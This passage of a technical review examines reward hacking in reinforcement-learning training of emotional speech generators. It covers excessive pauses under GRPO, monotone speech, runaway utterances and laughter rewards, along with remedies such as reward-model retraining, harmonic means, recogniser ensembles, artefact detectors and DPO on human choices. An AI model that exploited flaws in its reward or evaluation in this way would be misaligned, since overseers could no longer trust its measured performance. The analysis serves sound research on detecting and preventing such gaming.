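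After fine-tuning alone, the generator's pauses almost exactly matched the professionals'. After GRPO, it was silent for more than twice as long as they were, and silence made up 42% of its speaking time, compared with 28% of theirs. Its speech ran 8.4 seconds longer, with 6.1 seconds of that from added silence and the rest from slower speech. Its pitch also varied 18% more than in the professionals' recordings, compared with 2% more after fine-tuning. The listeners' average rating fell from 3.55 to 2.70, almost to its level before any training.

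Han and colleagues show the reward model's scores for one example sentence. The professional's recording scored 2.668 and two generated versions scored 3.496 and 3.67, although the paper's text doesn't identify the systems that produced the two versions. The reward used in training maps these scores to a range from 0 to 1, giving 0.94, 0.97 and 0.98. GRPO magnifies these small differences, so a consistent bonus for pausing can still steer the training.

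### Why the safeguards did not prevent the pauses

Han and colleagues describe a single GRPO set-up with two safeguards, a KL penalty (β = 0.1) and a reward for correct pronunciation. The only difference they mention for the run with the long pauses is that its reward model stayed fixed, so both safeguards were probably active, though the paper doesn't confirm this. If they were, there are good reasons why they didn't prevent the pauses.

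A longer pause consists of tokens that the reference model already considers likely. Suppose that during a pause the reference model continues the silence with a probability of 0.9 at each token, which gives an average pause of 10 tokens. Raising the probability to 0.95 doubles the average to 20. The divergence is

$$0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.017$$

nats per silent token, which costs 0.0017 with β at 0.1. Even added up over all 20 tokens, the penalty is only 0.03.

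The pronunciation reward depends on the share of syllables that a speech recogniser gets wrong:

$$R_{\text{pron}} = 1 - \tanh(3 \times \text{syllable error rate}).$$

Silence adds no syllable errors, so this reward does not penalise it. The generator's error rate did rise, from 9.9% after fine-tuning to 11.6%, but that lowers the reward only from about 0.71 to 0.67. Han and colleagues combined the two rewards with a harmonic mean so that a high value of one could not make up for a very low value of the other, but the voice could become tiresome without either value becoming very low.

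Their stopping rule also relied on the reward. Training ended once the average reward had not improved for 1,000 steps, so a generator that kept gaining reward by adding pauses would keep training.

### Retraining the reward model on the generator's speech

The repair gives the reward model the examples it lacked. Its first stage has four steps, which Han and colleagues carried out five times:

1. They train the generator with GRPO against the current reward model and save every clip it produces.
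2. They keep the clips with a syllable error rate below 15% whose scores fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles.
3. They label these clips as middling, better than the neutral speech but worse than the professionals' recordings, and add them to the reward model's training data.
4. They retrain the reward model on the enlarged data.

The training data now includes clips with too many pauses, ranked below real recordings. For the example sentence, the original reward model scored one generated clip a full point above the professional's recording. When the two become a training pair with the recording ranked higher, those scores give a loss of 1.31, nearly twice the loss for a tie. To reduce it, the reward model has to learn a feature that separates the generated clip from the recording, and excessive silence is an obvious candidate. After retraining, it gave both generated clips lower scores.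 If the generator then learns another way to raise its score, clips that use it enter the data in the next round.

The new clips are labelled by assumption, so nobody has to listen to them. The filter discards the top tenth of scores, where the worst gaming may be, but repeated rounds can make up for that because a trick that works will spread to more ordinary clips. A harder problem is that the labels rank every generated clip below the professionals' recordings, however good it is. The older listeners rated those recordings only 3.45, lower than the final voice. The labels help keep the generator close to human speech, but they would penalise it wherever it improved on the professionals.

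This first stage brought the pauses back to nearly normal, and syllable errors fell. The listeners' rating recovered only to 3.54, the same as after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began.

The rating of 3.78 came after a second stage, which used 5,000 additional sentences without professional recordings. Han and colleagues grouped the generated clips by syllable error rate and ranked the clips in each group by the reward model's score. They chose clips at five points in each ranking and assigned them rewards that rose steadily from lowest to highest. They then added these clips to the reward model's training data, retrained it, and trained the generator again. The new clips expose the reward model to more varied text, but their labels can't correct any mistaken preference it has, because they are based on its own scores.

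### How much eight listeners can show

The listeners were native Cantonese speakers aged 66 to 83, and each system contributed ten utterances. This is enough data to show that ratings fell after GRPO with the fixed reward model, since the difference of 0.85 is about three times its margin of error of 0.27 if the two sets of ratings are treated as independent. The extra silence was also measured physically, so it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Together, these results are a clearer case of gaming than the mouth clicks that Wang and colleagues reported, where the loss of naturalness could have been chance.

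The improvement over fine-tuning is less certain. By the same calculation, the second stage's lead is 0.23, with a margin of 0.21. Han and colleagues report that this lead is statistically significant, using a signed-rank test corrected for multiple comparisons. They also report p-values below 0.01 for two larger differences. If the test had treated the eight listeners as its units, the smallest possible p-value would be 2/2⁸, or 0.008, and correcting for at least four comparisons would raise it above 0.03. The test must therefore have counted utterances or single ratings. Its result supports a conclusion about these eight listeners, but another eight might have different tastes.

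The experiment also doesn't show what caused the improvement, because the second stage added new sentences, new labels and another round of GRPO at once. To separate their effects, Han and colleagues could have trained the first-stage generator on the same 5,000 sentences without updating its reward model again, and had the listeners rate that voice too.

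## Do additional rewards or several recognisers stop the gaming?

The generator trained for older listeners probably had a pronunciation reward as well as a style reward, but silence adds no pronunciation errors, so the extra reward did not discourage its long pauses. Suppose a trick raises the emotion score by $a$ and lowers another score, which counts with weight $w$, by $q$. The trick still pays whenever

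$$a > wq.$$

An additional reward protects only the qualities it measures. If a click adds 0.10 to the emotion score and takes 0.04 off a quality score, any weight above 2.5 on the quality score means that clicking lowers the total reward. If a pause takes nothing off the quality score, no weight on that score will discourage pausing.

### Rewards for other qualities

*EMORL-TTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used three rewards, all for expression. The emotion reward is 5 points if a classifier based on emotion2vec picks the requested emotion and −1 if it doesn't. For intensity, another model rates the clip's valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7, and the distance between these ratings and those of typical neutral speech is used to measure how strong the emotion is. The clip earns one point if that distance falls in the requested band (weak, medium or strong) and up to one more for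 being close to the band's middle. The emphasis reward compares the pitch and loudness of a word marked for emphasis with those of the rest of the sentence.

Li and colleagues add up the raw points, so each reward's influence depends on its scale. A correct emotion label earns six points more than a wrong one, while intensity earns at most two. Scale also matters within the emphasis reward, which gives partial credit for the fraction by which a word's pitch and loudness exceed the sentence average. The reward uses the logarithm of pitch but not of loudness. Raising a word from an average of 200 hertz to 300 lifts the natural logarithm from 5.30 to 5.70, which earns 0.08 points, whereas making it twice as loud as the average earns a full point. The generator gets another point if the word has the highest pitch in the sentence and one more if it is the loudest. Apart from these bonuses, it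 gains far more from raising loudness than from raising pitch.

The intensity reward is useful because it sets a target level, so a generator prompted for medium anger loses points if it sounds furious. The DiffRO reward, by contrast, keeps rising as the recogniser's confidence increases.

None of the three rewards measures sound quality or intelligibility, yet the paper reports no gaming. Reinforcement learning raised emotion2vec's accuracy on the generated speech from 81% to 88%. Thirty listeners identified the intended emotion in 76% of clips before this training and 89% after it, so their accuracy rose at least as much as the recogniser's. Their quality ratings hardly changed, from 4.92 to 4.94 out of 5, but ratings so close to the maximum can't show much difference between voices, and the paper gives no word error rate. Some of its summary figures also need checking, since it says listeners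 told strong from medium emotion in 65% of pairs on average, but the figures for individual emotions run from 67% to 82%.

The *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a broader set of rewards, covering character errors, similarity to the target speaker, emotion and laughter. The laughter reward applies when the text contains at least two laughter syllables in a row, such as "ha ha". The generator earns a point if a laughter detector finds a laugh there and a speech recogniser transcribes nothing. It gets no point if the recogniser transcribes the syllables, presumably because the voice has read them out instead of laughing. This partly offsets the penalty on laughing from a reward for correct words.

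| Weight of laughter reward | Character errors | Speaker similarity | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.11% | 76.3 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2.86% | 74.6 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 3.18% | 74.8 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 3.06% | 74.8 | 0.72 |

The emotion score was higher when the laughter reward had more weight. The developers interpret this as better emotional expression, but the score would also rise if the recogniser treated a laugh as evidence of happiness, even if the rest of the sentence stayed flat. The experiment didn't test the other rewards without the laughter reward, so the table doesn't show how much of the first increase, from 0.44 to 0.64, came from laughter.

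One reward can also reduce another's influence on training. GRPO learns nothing from a group of clips that all have the same score, so the developers tried drawing new clips whenever that happened. Character errors and speaker similarity improved, but the emotion score fell to 0.44, compared with 0.565 under ordinary GRPO and 0.525 before any reinforcement learning. They attribute the drop to emotion scores clustering near 0 and 1, while the other scores vary from clip to clip. Drawing again therefore easily produced clips that differed in pronunciation or similarity, but not in emotion. They then ignored differences in speaker similarity when deciding whether to draw again.

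The report also warns that loose limits on training lead to reward hacking. GRPO normally restricts how far one update can change a token's probability, and GLM-TTS initially clipped the ratio of new to old probability to between 0.8 and 1.3. When the developers relaxed these limits during training, the emotion score reached 0.885, compared with 0.720 under fixed limits. They write that pronunciation became less clear, though the character error rate was 2.21% in both cases. They give no example of the hacking, and the report's only listener ratings concern the vocoder.

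### When a voice has to stay the same person's

Rewards for speaker similarity discourage the generator from drifting into a different voice, but they can conflict with rewards for emotion, because people sound less like themselves when they are emotional. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlexiVoice*, ran into this conflict with a generator meant to take its style from a written instruction and its voice from a reference recording. To teach it to keep the two sources separate, they often gave it contradictory inputs, such as a happy instruction with a sad recording.

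Chen and colleagues used emotion2vec's probability for the requested emotion as their emotion reward. For the voice, they compared speaker similarity, a number between 0 and 1, with speaker verification, which is 1 if a model decides that both clips come from the same speaker and 0 otherwise. The generator improved substantially on tests of emotion when trained with verification, but stayed much the same or got worse with similarity. They explain that the similarity model responds to pitch and emotion as well as the character of the voice, so an expressive clip gets a high emotion score and a low similarity score.

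FlexiVoice standardises each reward separately within a group of clips, then adds the results. This can work very badly for the similarity reward, as a made-up group of four clips shows.

| Clip | Emotion | Similarity | Advantage with similarity | Advantage with verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0 | −1.34 |

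The similarity scores hardly differ, but standardising enlarges their differences until they exactly cancel those in the emotion scores. If all four clips pass verification, they receive the same verification reward, which standardising reduces to zero, leaving the emotion reward unaffected. If one clip in a group of eight fails, its standardised verification reward is −2.65, while the others receive +0.38 each. Verification therefore penalises a clip heavily, but only once its voice is no longer recognisable.

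*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* reports a worse result from a similarity reward. The researchers added it because a reward for correct transcription had made the speech monotone. Similarity scores rose, but character errors increased sharply, and some utterances did not stop when the text ended.

FlexiVoice's results may show gaming, though the paper doesn't describe them that way. On Chinese text without a reference recording, emotion2vec assigned the requested emotion to 99.8% of the generated clips, up from 78.4% before post-training. The figure for the human recordings was only 61.6%. Post-training also reduced the generated speech's similarity to the human recordings in emotion2vec's internal representation from 0.76 to 0.72, and character errors rose from 5.0% to 7.6%. Listeners compared the emotional expression with that of human speech on a scale from −2 to 2, giving an average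 of 0.75 before post-training and 0.60 after it, with margins of about 0.4. The training seems to have produced speech that fits the recogniser's categories better than human speech does, without making it more expressive to people.

The emotion reward may not be the cause, because FlexiVoice first went through DPO on acted recordings. In English, DPO alone raised average accuracy across four tests from 54.9% to 83.2%, and GRPO with the two rewards added only 5.3 points. The paper gives no such breakdown for Chinese. The listeners' average rose in other comparisons, from −0.12 to 0.91 on the same test in English and from −1.50 to −0.36 in Chinese with a neutral reference recording. Each of these averages comes from five clips per system, each rated by at least three people.

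### Adding scores or balancing them

The rule for combining rewards decides whether a very good score on one can pay for a very bad score on another. Suppose one clip scores 0.95 for emotion and 0.30 for intelligibility, while another scores 0.60 on both. The arithmetic mean prefers the lopsided clip, by 0.625 to 0.60. The harmonic mean of two scores $a$ and $b$ is

$$H = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

which gives 0.456 for the lopsided clip and 0.60 for the balanced one. The difference shows up in the direction of training too. At 0.95 and 0.30, a small gain in intelligibility raises the harmonic mean ten times as much as an equal gain in emotion, because the ratio of the two slopes is $a^2/b^2$. Under the arithmetic mean, both gains count the same.

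DiffRO's original reward also favours balance because it adds logarithms, which gives the lopsided clip −1.26 and the balanced one −1.02. Standardising rewards and then adding them, as FlexiVoice does, doesn't favour balance, so a clip far above its group's average for emotion can still win with poor intelligibility. The harmonic mean has to combine the raw scores before they are standardised, because it only makes sense for positive numbers and half of a group's standardised scores are typically negative.

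Another option is to apply a penalty only where the fault occurs. *M5-TTS* (2026) describes a generator whose rewards for speaker similarity and pauses apply to the whole clip, with weights of 1.0 and 0.5. The penalty for character errors applies only to the audio for the wrong characters. A mispronounced word therefore doesn't lower the reward for the rest of the sentence, and expressive speech elsewhere doesn't offset the penalty.

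None of these rules helps with damage that no score measures, and the harmonic mean in the study with older listeners did not protect against long pauses.

### HPRO: separate codes for words and style

Nie and colleagues tried to reduce the conflict between rewards by changing the reward model. In HPRO (Hierarchical Progressive Reward Optimization), the generator still produces ordinary CosyVoice 2 speech tokens, which mix words and emotion. The reward model, called the HD-Emo codec, converts them into two new streams of tokens, one for content and one for style.

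Each stream comes from a separate network, which ends in a bottleneck that rounds its output to a small set of codes, 1,296 for content and 64 for style. The content network learns only from a speech recognition task, in which a decoder has to recover the text. The style network learns to predict emotion2vec's probabilities for the whole sentence and another model's valence, arousal and dominance for each word. A further network recombines the two streams to reconstruct the original speech tokens, which forces the style stream to keep the prosody that the content stream leaves out. Nie and colleagues stop the reconstruction error from changing the content network, because that network could otherwise reduce the error by storing melody and rhythm too.

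The style stream has no equally strict safeguard against carrying words. If it runs at 25 tokens a second, 64 codes can carry up to 150 bits a second. Speech contains perhaps a dozen phonemes a second, which would need only 60 bits at five bits each. The small codebook therefore limits how much information the style stream can carry, but doesn't guarantee that it holds only style.

Once the codec is trained, Nie and colleagues freeze it and use its gradient to train the generator, with the same Gumbel-Softmax technique as DiffRO. They introduce the rewards in three stages:

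1. **Frame level.** The generator's content and style features should match those of a real recording at each moment.
2. **Word level.** The words should be correct, and valence, arousal and dominance should follow the recording from word to word.
3. **Sentence level.** The predicted mix of emotions for the whole sentence should match emotion2vec's probabilities for the target.

Earlier rewards stay in place when new ones are added, and a KL penalty applies throughout. Nie and colleagues regard an overall emotion score as easy to hack, so the order is meant to anchor the speech in detail before the generator is trained on that score. The Gumbel-Softmax temperature falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0.8, which makes the choice of tokens sharper at each stage.

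For the word-level emotion reward, Nie and colleagues use the concordance correlation coefficient. One way to write it is

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2rs}{1 + s^2 + d^2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the generated and the target values, $s$ is the standard deviation of the generated values divided by that of the target values, and $d$ is the gap between the two averages, also divided by the target's standard deviation. A perfect match gives 1. If the generated arousal rises and falls at the right words but only half as strongly, the result is 0.8, and if it rises and falls twice as strongly, the result is also 0.8. Exaggeration costs as much as flatness. The reward therefore doesn't push the voice towards an extreme in the way that a classifier's probability can.

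This protection requires recorded speech. DiffRO's emotion stage needed only texts and emotion labels, while HPRO compares the generator's output with recordings of the same sentences, including 40 hours of highly expressive speech. The frame-level reward in particular is close to supervised training with a different measure of error, so it has some of the limits of learning from recordings.

Nie and colleagues tested the parts of the reward by removing them one at a time. In the table, emotional similarity compares the finished speech with the target emotion, and emotional movement is the CCC described above. They calculated both on the finished audio with external models, but these were of the same kinds as the models used to compute the reward.

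| Training | Word errors | Emotional movement | Emotional similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5.42% | 0.297 | 0.641 |
| All rewards (HPRO) | 4.02% | 0.339 | 0.672 |
| No content rewards | 13.61% | 0.285 | 0.584 |
| No emotion rewards | 3.80% | 0.295 | 0.637 |
| No frame-level rewards | 4.97% | 0.333 | 0.608 |
| No word-level emotion reward | 4.10% | 0.310 | 0.659 |
| Simulated DiffRO | 4.35% | 0.315 | 0.662 |

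Without the content rewards, the generator got more than three times as many words wrong as with the full set of rewards. Nie and colleagues take this as proof that unrestrained training on emotion destroys the words. But emotional similarity also fell well below its level after training on recordings alone, so the generator did not simply trade clear words for stronger emotion. It may have satisfied the style reward only in its tokens, as in the DiffRO experiment on poor sound quality, while the finished audio became garbled. The paper doesn't report the reward during this run, so readers can't tell whether the generator gamed it or just failed to learn.

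The simulated DiffRO drops the frame-level rewards and the word-level emotion reward but keeps the others. Its word error rate of 4.35% is only slightly worse than HPRO's and better than that of the voice trained on recordings alone, so any damage from the simpler reward was mild. The comparison can't show that separating words from style helps, because both systems use the same codec with separate tokens. To test the separation, Nie and colleagues would have to apply the same rewards through a single-stream codec.

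The benefit of introducing the rewards gradually is uncertain for a different reason. Nie and colleagues state that every model they compared received all its rewards at once, yet the HPRO row matches the three-stage training result in another table on all four reported measures. If they reused that result, the other rows differ from it in both rewards and schedule. Either way, the paper shows no advantage for the gradual schedule.

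HPRO's clearest gain is in intelligibility. Eighteen listeners rated it at 4.17 for naturalness and 3.65 for emotional fit, compared with 4.09 and 3.53 for CosyVoice 2. If the published standard deviations describe differences between listeners, these leads of 0.08 and 0.12 have margins of error of about 0.19 and 0.25, so both could be chance. IndexTTS2, a generator that takes its emotion from the text, scored highest for emotional fit (3.69) and lowest for naturalness (4.03).

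### Asking several recognisers

Instead of measuring other qualities, a developer can measure emotion several times. A group of models that score the same thing is called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of $k$ models:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2.$$

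The last of these subtracts the variance between the models' scores, so it penalises clips on which they disagree. Suppose five emotion recognisers score a natural clip at 0.72, 0.71, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. They score a clip with a mouth click at 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.21, because the click misleads three of them.

| Rule | Natural clip | Clip with click |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.73 |
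| Worst case | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The click raises the score under the mean, lowers it considerably under the worst case, and lowers it only slightly under the variance penalty. Coste and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.5, but their text models' scores had no fixed range. Recogniser probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their variance can't exceed 0.25 and this λ can subtract at most 0.125. A developer would probably need a larger λ. Using the worst case requires putting the recognisers' scores on a common scale first. Otherwise, a recogniser that is usually less confident than the rest will nearly always give the lowest score, and the reward will depend almost entirely on that recogniser.

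All three rules depend on the models making different mistakes. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}.$$

Averaging five recognisers leaves 20% of the original variance if their errors are independent, but 84% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the second case, 80% of the original variance comes from an error that all the recognisers share. Averaging can't reduce that shared error, so 80% would remain even with a thousand recognisers.

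Averaging several recognisers improves selection much less when their errors are correlated. In the earlier example of 16 clips, a single recogniser picked one whose expressiveness was 1.25 standard deviations above average, out of a possible 1.77. Averaging five recognisers would raise that to 1.61 if their errors were independent, but only to 1.30 if their errors had a correlation of 0.8.

Emotion recognisers probably make correlated errors. Many are trained on the same few collections of acted speech, and the reward models in DiffRO and HPRO were trained on emotion2vec's labels, so adding emotion2vec to an ensemble with either of them would provide little new information. Recognisers' errors still differ, though. When Gao, Guo and Qin trained a generator with a recogniser other than emotion2vec, that recogniser labelled 89.8% of segments correctly and emotion2vec labelled 68.9% correctly,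 so the two must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the segments. A developer could measure the correlation by having several recognisers and human listeners label the same synthetic clips. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (2026) describes a suitable mix of human recordings, synthesised speech and output from spoken dialogue models.

A limited search of preprints found no speech generator trained on an ensemble of emotion recognisers. Wang and colleagues hardened a single recogniser. EMORL-TTS and HPRO come closest to an ensemble because each combines an emotion classifier with a model of valence, arousal and dominance. But the two models within each system measure different things, and the developers add their scores, so a large error in one can outweigh a sensible score from the other.

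### Ensembles in text models

The main evidence for ensembles therefore comes from text. Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with open models, using a reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. Their ensembles had five smaller reward models trained on the same data, each with a different random starting point and order of examples. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

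Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average single model's, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. The gold score never declined with the worst-case or variance-penalty methods, but it did with the plain mean when the labels were noisy, as one would expect if a few badly mistaken scores can distort the average.

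Reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method for training language models on a reward, was harder to control. Using the worst case or the variance penalty delayed and reduced the decline, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and this considerably limited the language model's improvement. In practice, the ensemble let the language model move further from its starting point.

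The ensemble helped even though these five models shared their data and pretraining, and so must have had many errors in common. Differences between the models probably matter most for outputs unlike the training data, where each model's score depends more on chance details of its training. If so, an ensemble might help against clicks and other unusual sounds. But Coste and colleagues note that taking the lowest score works only while at least one model doesn't overrate the output. If every recogniser has learned from acted speech that sharp bursts go with anger, the lowest score will also be too high.

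Greater variety in training seems to help. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles work better when each model is also pretrained separately from a different random seed, as reported in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024). Pretraining several large language models takes a lot of computation, and later work has mostly looked for ways to reduce it. *Scalable Ensembling* gives one shared network several small output layers and takes the lowest of their scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) seeks an uncertainty estimate that works with any single reward model, to avoid the memory and computation that ensembles require. Both approaches give up some of the variety that separate pretraining provides, so outputs that mislead the shared network can mislead every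 score derived from it.

Computation is less of an obstacle in speech, because many emotion recognisers are compact classifiers. Running five of them on a finished clip takes little computation compared with generating it. Recognisers that differ from one another are harder to find, but developers could look for ones trained on different languages, on spontaneous instead of acted speech, or on ratings from different groups of people.

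### Detecting the artefacts themselves

If all the available recognisers overlook the same fault, a developer can train a model to detect it. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) did this for image generators in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, with several existing rewards. These included HPS, which predicts how much people will like a picture, and GDino, which checks whether the requested objects are present. HPS led to garish colours and GDino to simple scenes with the objects in the centre. Combining the two made training steadier but did not remove the problem. Under every reward, the model produced artefacts such as extra limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

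The researchers then paired 202 pictures containing artefacts with clean pictures for the same text. They checked how often each reward scored the clean picture higher, counting a tie as half.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 42% |
| HPS | 53% |
| GDino | 58% |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

Two of the rewards preferred the flawed picture more than half the time, which is worse than guessing, and GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. HPS and GDino measure different qualities, but neither is much use against artefacts, which explains why combining them helped little.

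The researchers built their own detector, ArtifactReward, without training a network. It prompts an existing vision-language model with the question of whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of "no" relative to "yes" as the score. To improve the question's wording, an automatic procedure collected pictures the model had misjudged, had a language model analyse the mistakes and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. About 200 labelled pictures were enough for this. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 202 test pairs were separate from these pictures, so the 80% may be an overestimate.

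Hong and colleagues then added the detector's score to the existing rewards and had GPT-4o rate the resulting images for realism and beauty. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* gives these ratings for the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 |
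| HPS + detector | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + GDino + detector | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures less realistic than those of the untrained model. Adding GDino brought realism to just above its starting level, and adding the detector instead raised it much further. Beauty fell both times the researchers added the detector, and they attribute the drop to less saturated colours.

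*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) treats human judgement as the test of reward hacking in images too. Hong and colleagues' evidence is indirect by that standard, because models scored all the benchmarks they used. The detector is also a learned reward. It stayed fixed during training and was wrong on about one pair in five, so a generator trained for longer could learn to produce artefacts that the detector doesn't detect.

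The same approach could suit speech. Developers could have people label a few hundred generated clips as clean or as containing clicks, harsh consonants or misplaced pauses, then build a detector from those labels and add it to the emotion reward. The detector would have to tolerate sounds that belong in expressive speech, such as sobs, just as the improved question for images has the model disregard deliberate artistic styles. It would also recognise mainly the faults already labelled, so a detector built to find clicks could have missed the long pauses that older listeners disliked. Developers would need to keep listening to the generator's new output and add examples as new artefacts appeared.

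## Does human feedback give a reward that is harder to game?

Developers can train a generator directly on people's choices between its clips, or on scores from a second model that has learned to predict such choices. Training directly on people's choices leaves no fixed score to exploit. However, people can judge only a small number of clips, while the second model can score millions, though with errors of its own.

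### A clearer voice that listeners liked less

In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues tried the direct approach on a Korean call-centre voice. They trained their generator, based on the one-billion-parameter model Llasa-1B, first on about 36,000 hours of Korean speech and then on 18 hours of one woman's side of conversations with customers.

The researchers first trained this voice with GRPO on 1.6 million texts. If $c$ is the character error rate and $\ell$ measures how uncertain the speech recogniser is about the words, the reward is

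$$R = \frac{1}{0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_\ell}, \qquad U_c = 1 - \tanh(\tau_c c), \qquad U_\ell = e^{-\ell/\tau_\ell},$$

where $\tau_c$ and $\tau_\ell$ are constants. Both terms depend on how easily a machine can recover the words. A flat delivery costs nothing under this reward, and it may even help if unusual melodies make words harder to recognise.

To compare the voices, 27 people listened to pairs of anonymous clips and chose the one with more natural pitch and flow, or declared a tie. The researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. On the usual scale, voice A should beat voice B with probability

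$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings.

| Voice | Character errors | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting voice | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO on transcription | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

The voice trained with GRPO had the lowest error rate of any voice in the test and also the lowest rating. It rated 396 points below the starting voice, which means listeners would prefer the starting voice in about 91% of comparisons. Its pitch varied less after training, which fits the researchers' description of the voice as monotone.

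Adding speaker similarity to the reward, with a weight of 0.2, led to the runaway utterances described earlier. A small share of clips could account for most of the 42.63% error rate, because added characters can push a clip's rate above 100%. The average would reach this level if one clip in ten had a rate of 400% and the rest stayed at 2.9%, so it doesn't mean that listeners couldn't understand nearly half the speech. Listeners still rated this voice 125 points above the monotone one. The paper calls the endless speech partial hacking of the reward, but doesn't explain why a reward that put half its weight on correct characters failed to prevent it.

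### Two hundred pairs at a time

The alternative was DPO on human choices. In each of three rounds, the current generator produced new pairs of clips, people picked the better clip in 200 pairs, and DPO updated the generator using only that round's pairs. The updated generator then became both the starting point and the reference model for the next round.

Unlike a fixed reward, fresh pairs let people hear an irritating trick that the generator learned in one round and vote against it in the next. The study with older listeners also retrained its reward model on new output, but it assumed the labels instead of collecting them from people. The drawback of the moving reference is that DPO keeps each round close to the previous one, so nothing ties the third voice to the original.

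The Elo rating that Shin and colleagues say "rises" to 1096.5 in the first round was higher than the GRPO voice's but lower than the starting voice's 1150. Only the second round produced a higher rating than the starting voice, and no round matched the starting voice's error rate. The researchers suggest that the clips in a pair become more alike over the rounds, so the generator learns less from each choice. That could explain why progress stopped, but not why the rating fell by 126 points in the third round.

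### What 596 votes can establish

The listeners cast 596 votes on nine voices, including three commercial ones. Nine voices make 36 pairs, so each pair received about 17 votes on average. If the votes were evenly spread and independent, the difference between two Elo ratings would have a margin of error of at least 80 points. The true margin is probably larger, because each person cast about 22 votes and ties carry less information. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

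The collapse under GRPO is about five times that margin, so there is little doubt that it is real. The second DPO round leads the starting voice by 40 points, which is only half the margin and corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons. Shrinking the margin to the size of that lead would take about 300 direct votes between the two voices. The fall from the second round to the third is more likely to be real than that lead.

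The study gives strong evidence that a transcription reward can ruin a voice's melody, and good evidence that training on 600 human choices did far less damage. It doesn't show that those choices improved the voice. It also doesn't compare human feedback with an emotion reward, because it tested prosody without an emotion recogniser. GRPO drew on 1.6 million texts while DPO used a few hundred pairs, so DPO may have done less damage partly because it optimised less.

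### Who picks the winner?

Training on "preferences" suggests training on people's opinions, but in emotional speech the preferences often come from somewhere else. The source matters because DPO still has a reward, even though no separate model computes it. The generator that best balances a reward $r$ against a KL penalty has the form

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

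where $y$ is a clip and $x$ the request. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that is the same for every clip of that request. DPO compares exactly these log-ratios within each pair, so it moves the generator towards whatever reward would explain the choices.

If an emotion recogniser labels the preference pairs, the recogniser is still the reward. Pairs can even exaggerate its quirks, because they record which clip scored higher but not by how much. If two clips are equally good and a click adds 0.01 to the score of one, that clip is preferred just as it would be if the click had added 0.5.

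*Emo-DPO* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs from English recordings in which ten speakers read the same sentences in five emotions. For a request for happy speech, the happy recording is the winner and the same sentence in another emotion is the loser. No listener or recogniser chose between them, so the generator can't exploit a recogniser's mistakes. But both clips are human recordings. If the generator starts adding a click to its speech, that click never appears in a losing clip, so training on the pairs doesn't directly discourage it.

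Training with DPO can also reduce the loss without making the winner more likely. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62 if the generator becomes half as likely to produce the winner and a tenth as likely to produce the loser. Gao and colleagues therefore added two losses that keep the generator close to the happy recording. *EmpDPO* (2026), which applies DPO to word emphasis, similarly reports that a few thousand pairs improved control of emphasis, provided that an additional training term kept the generator close to real speech.

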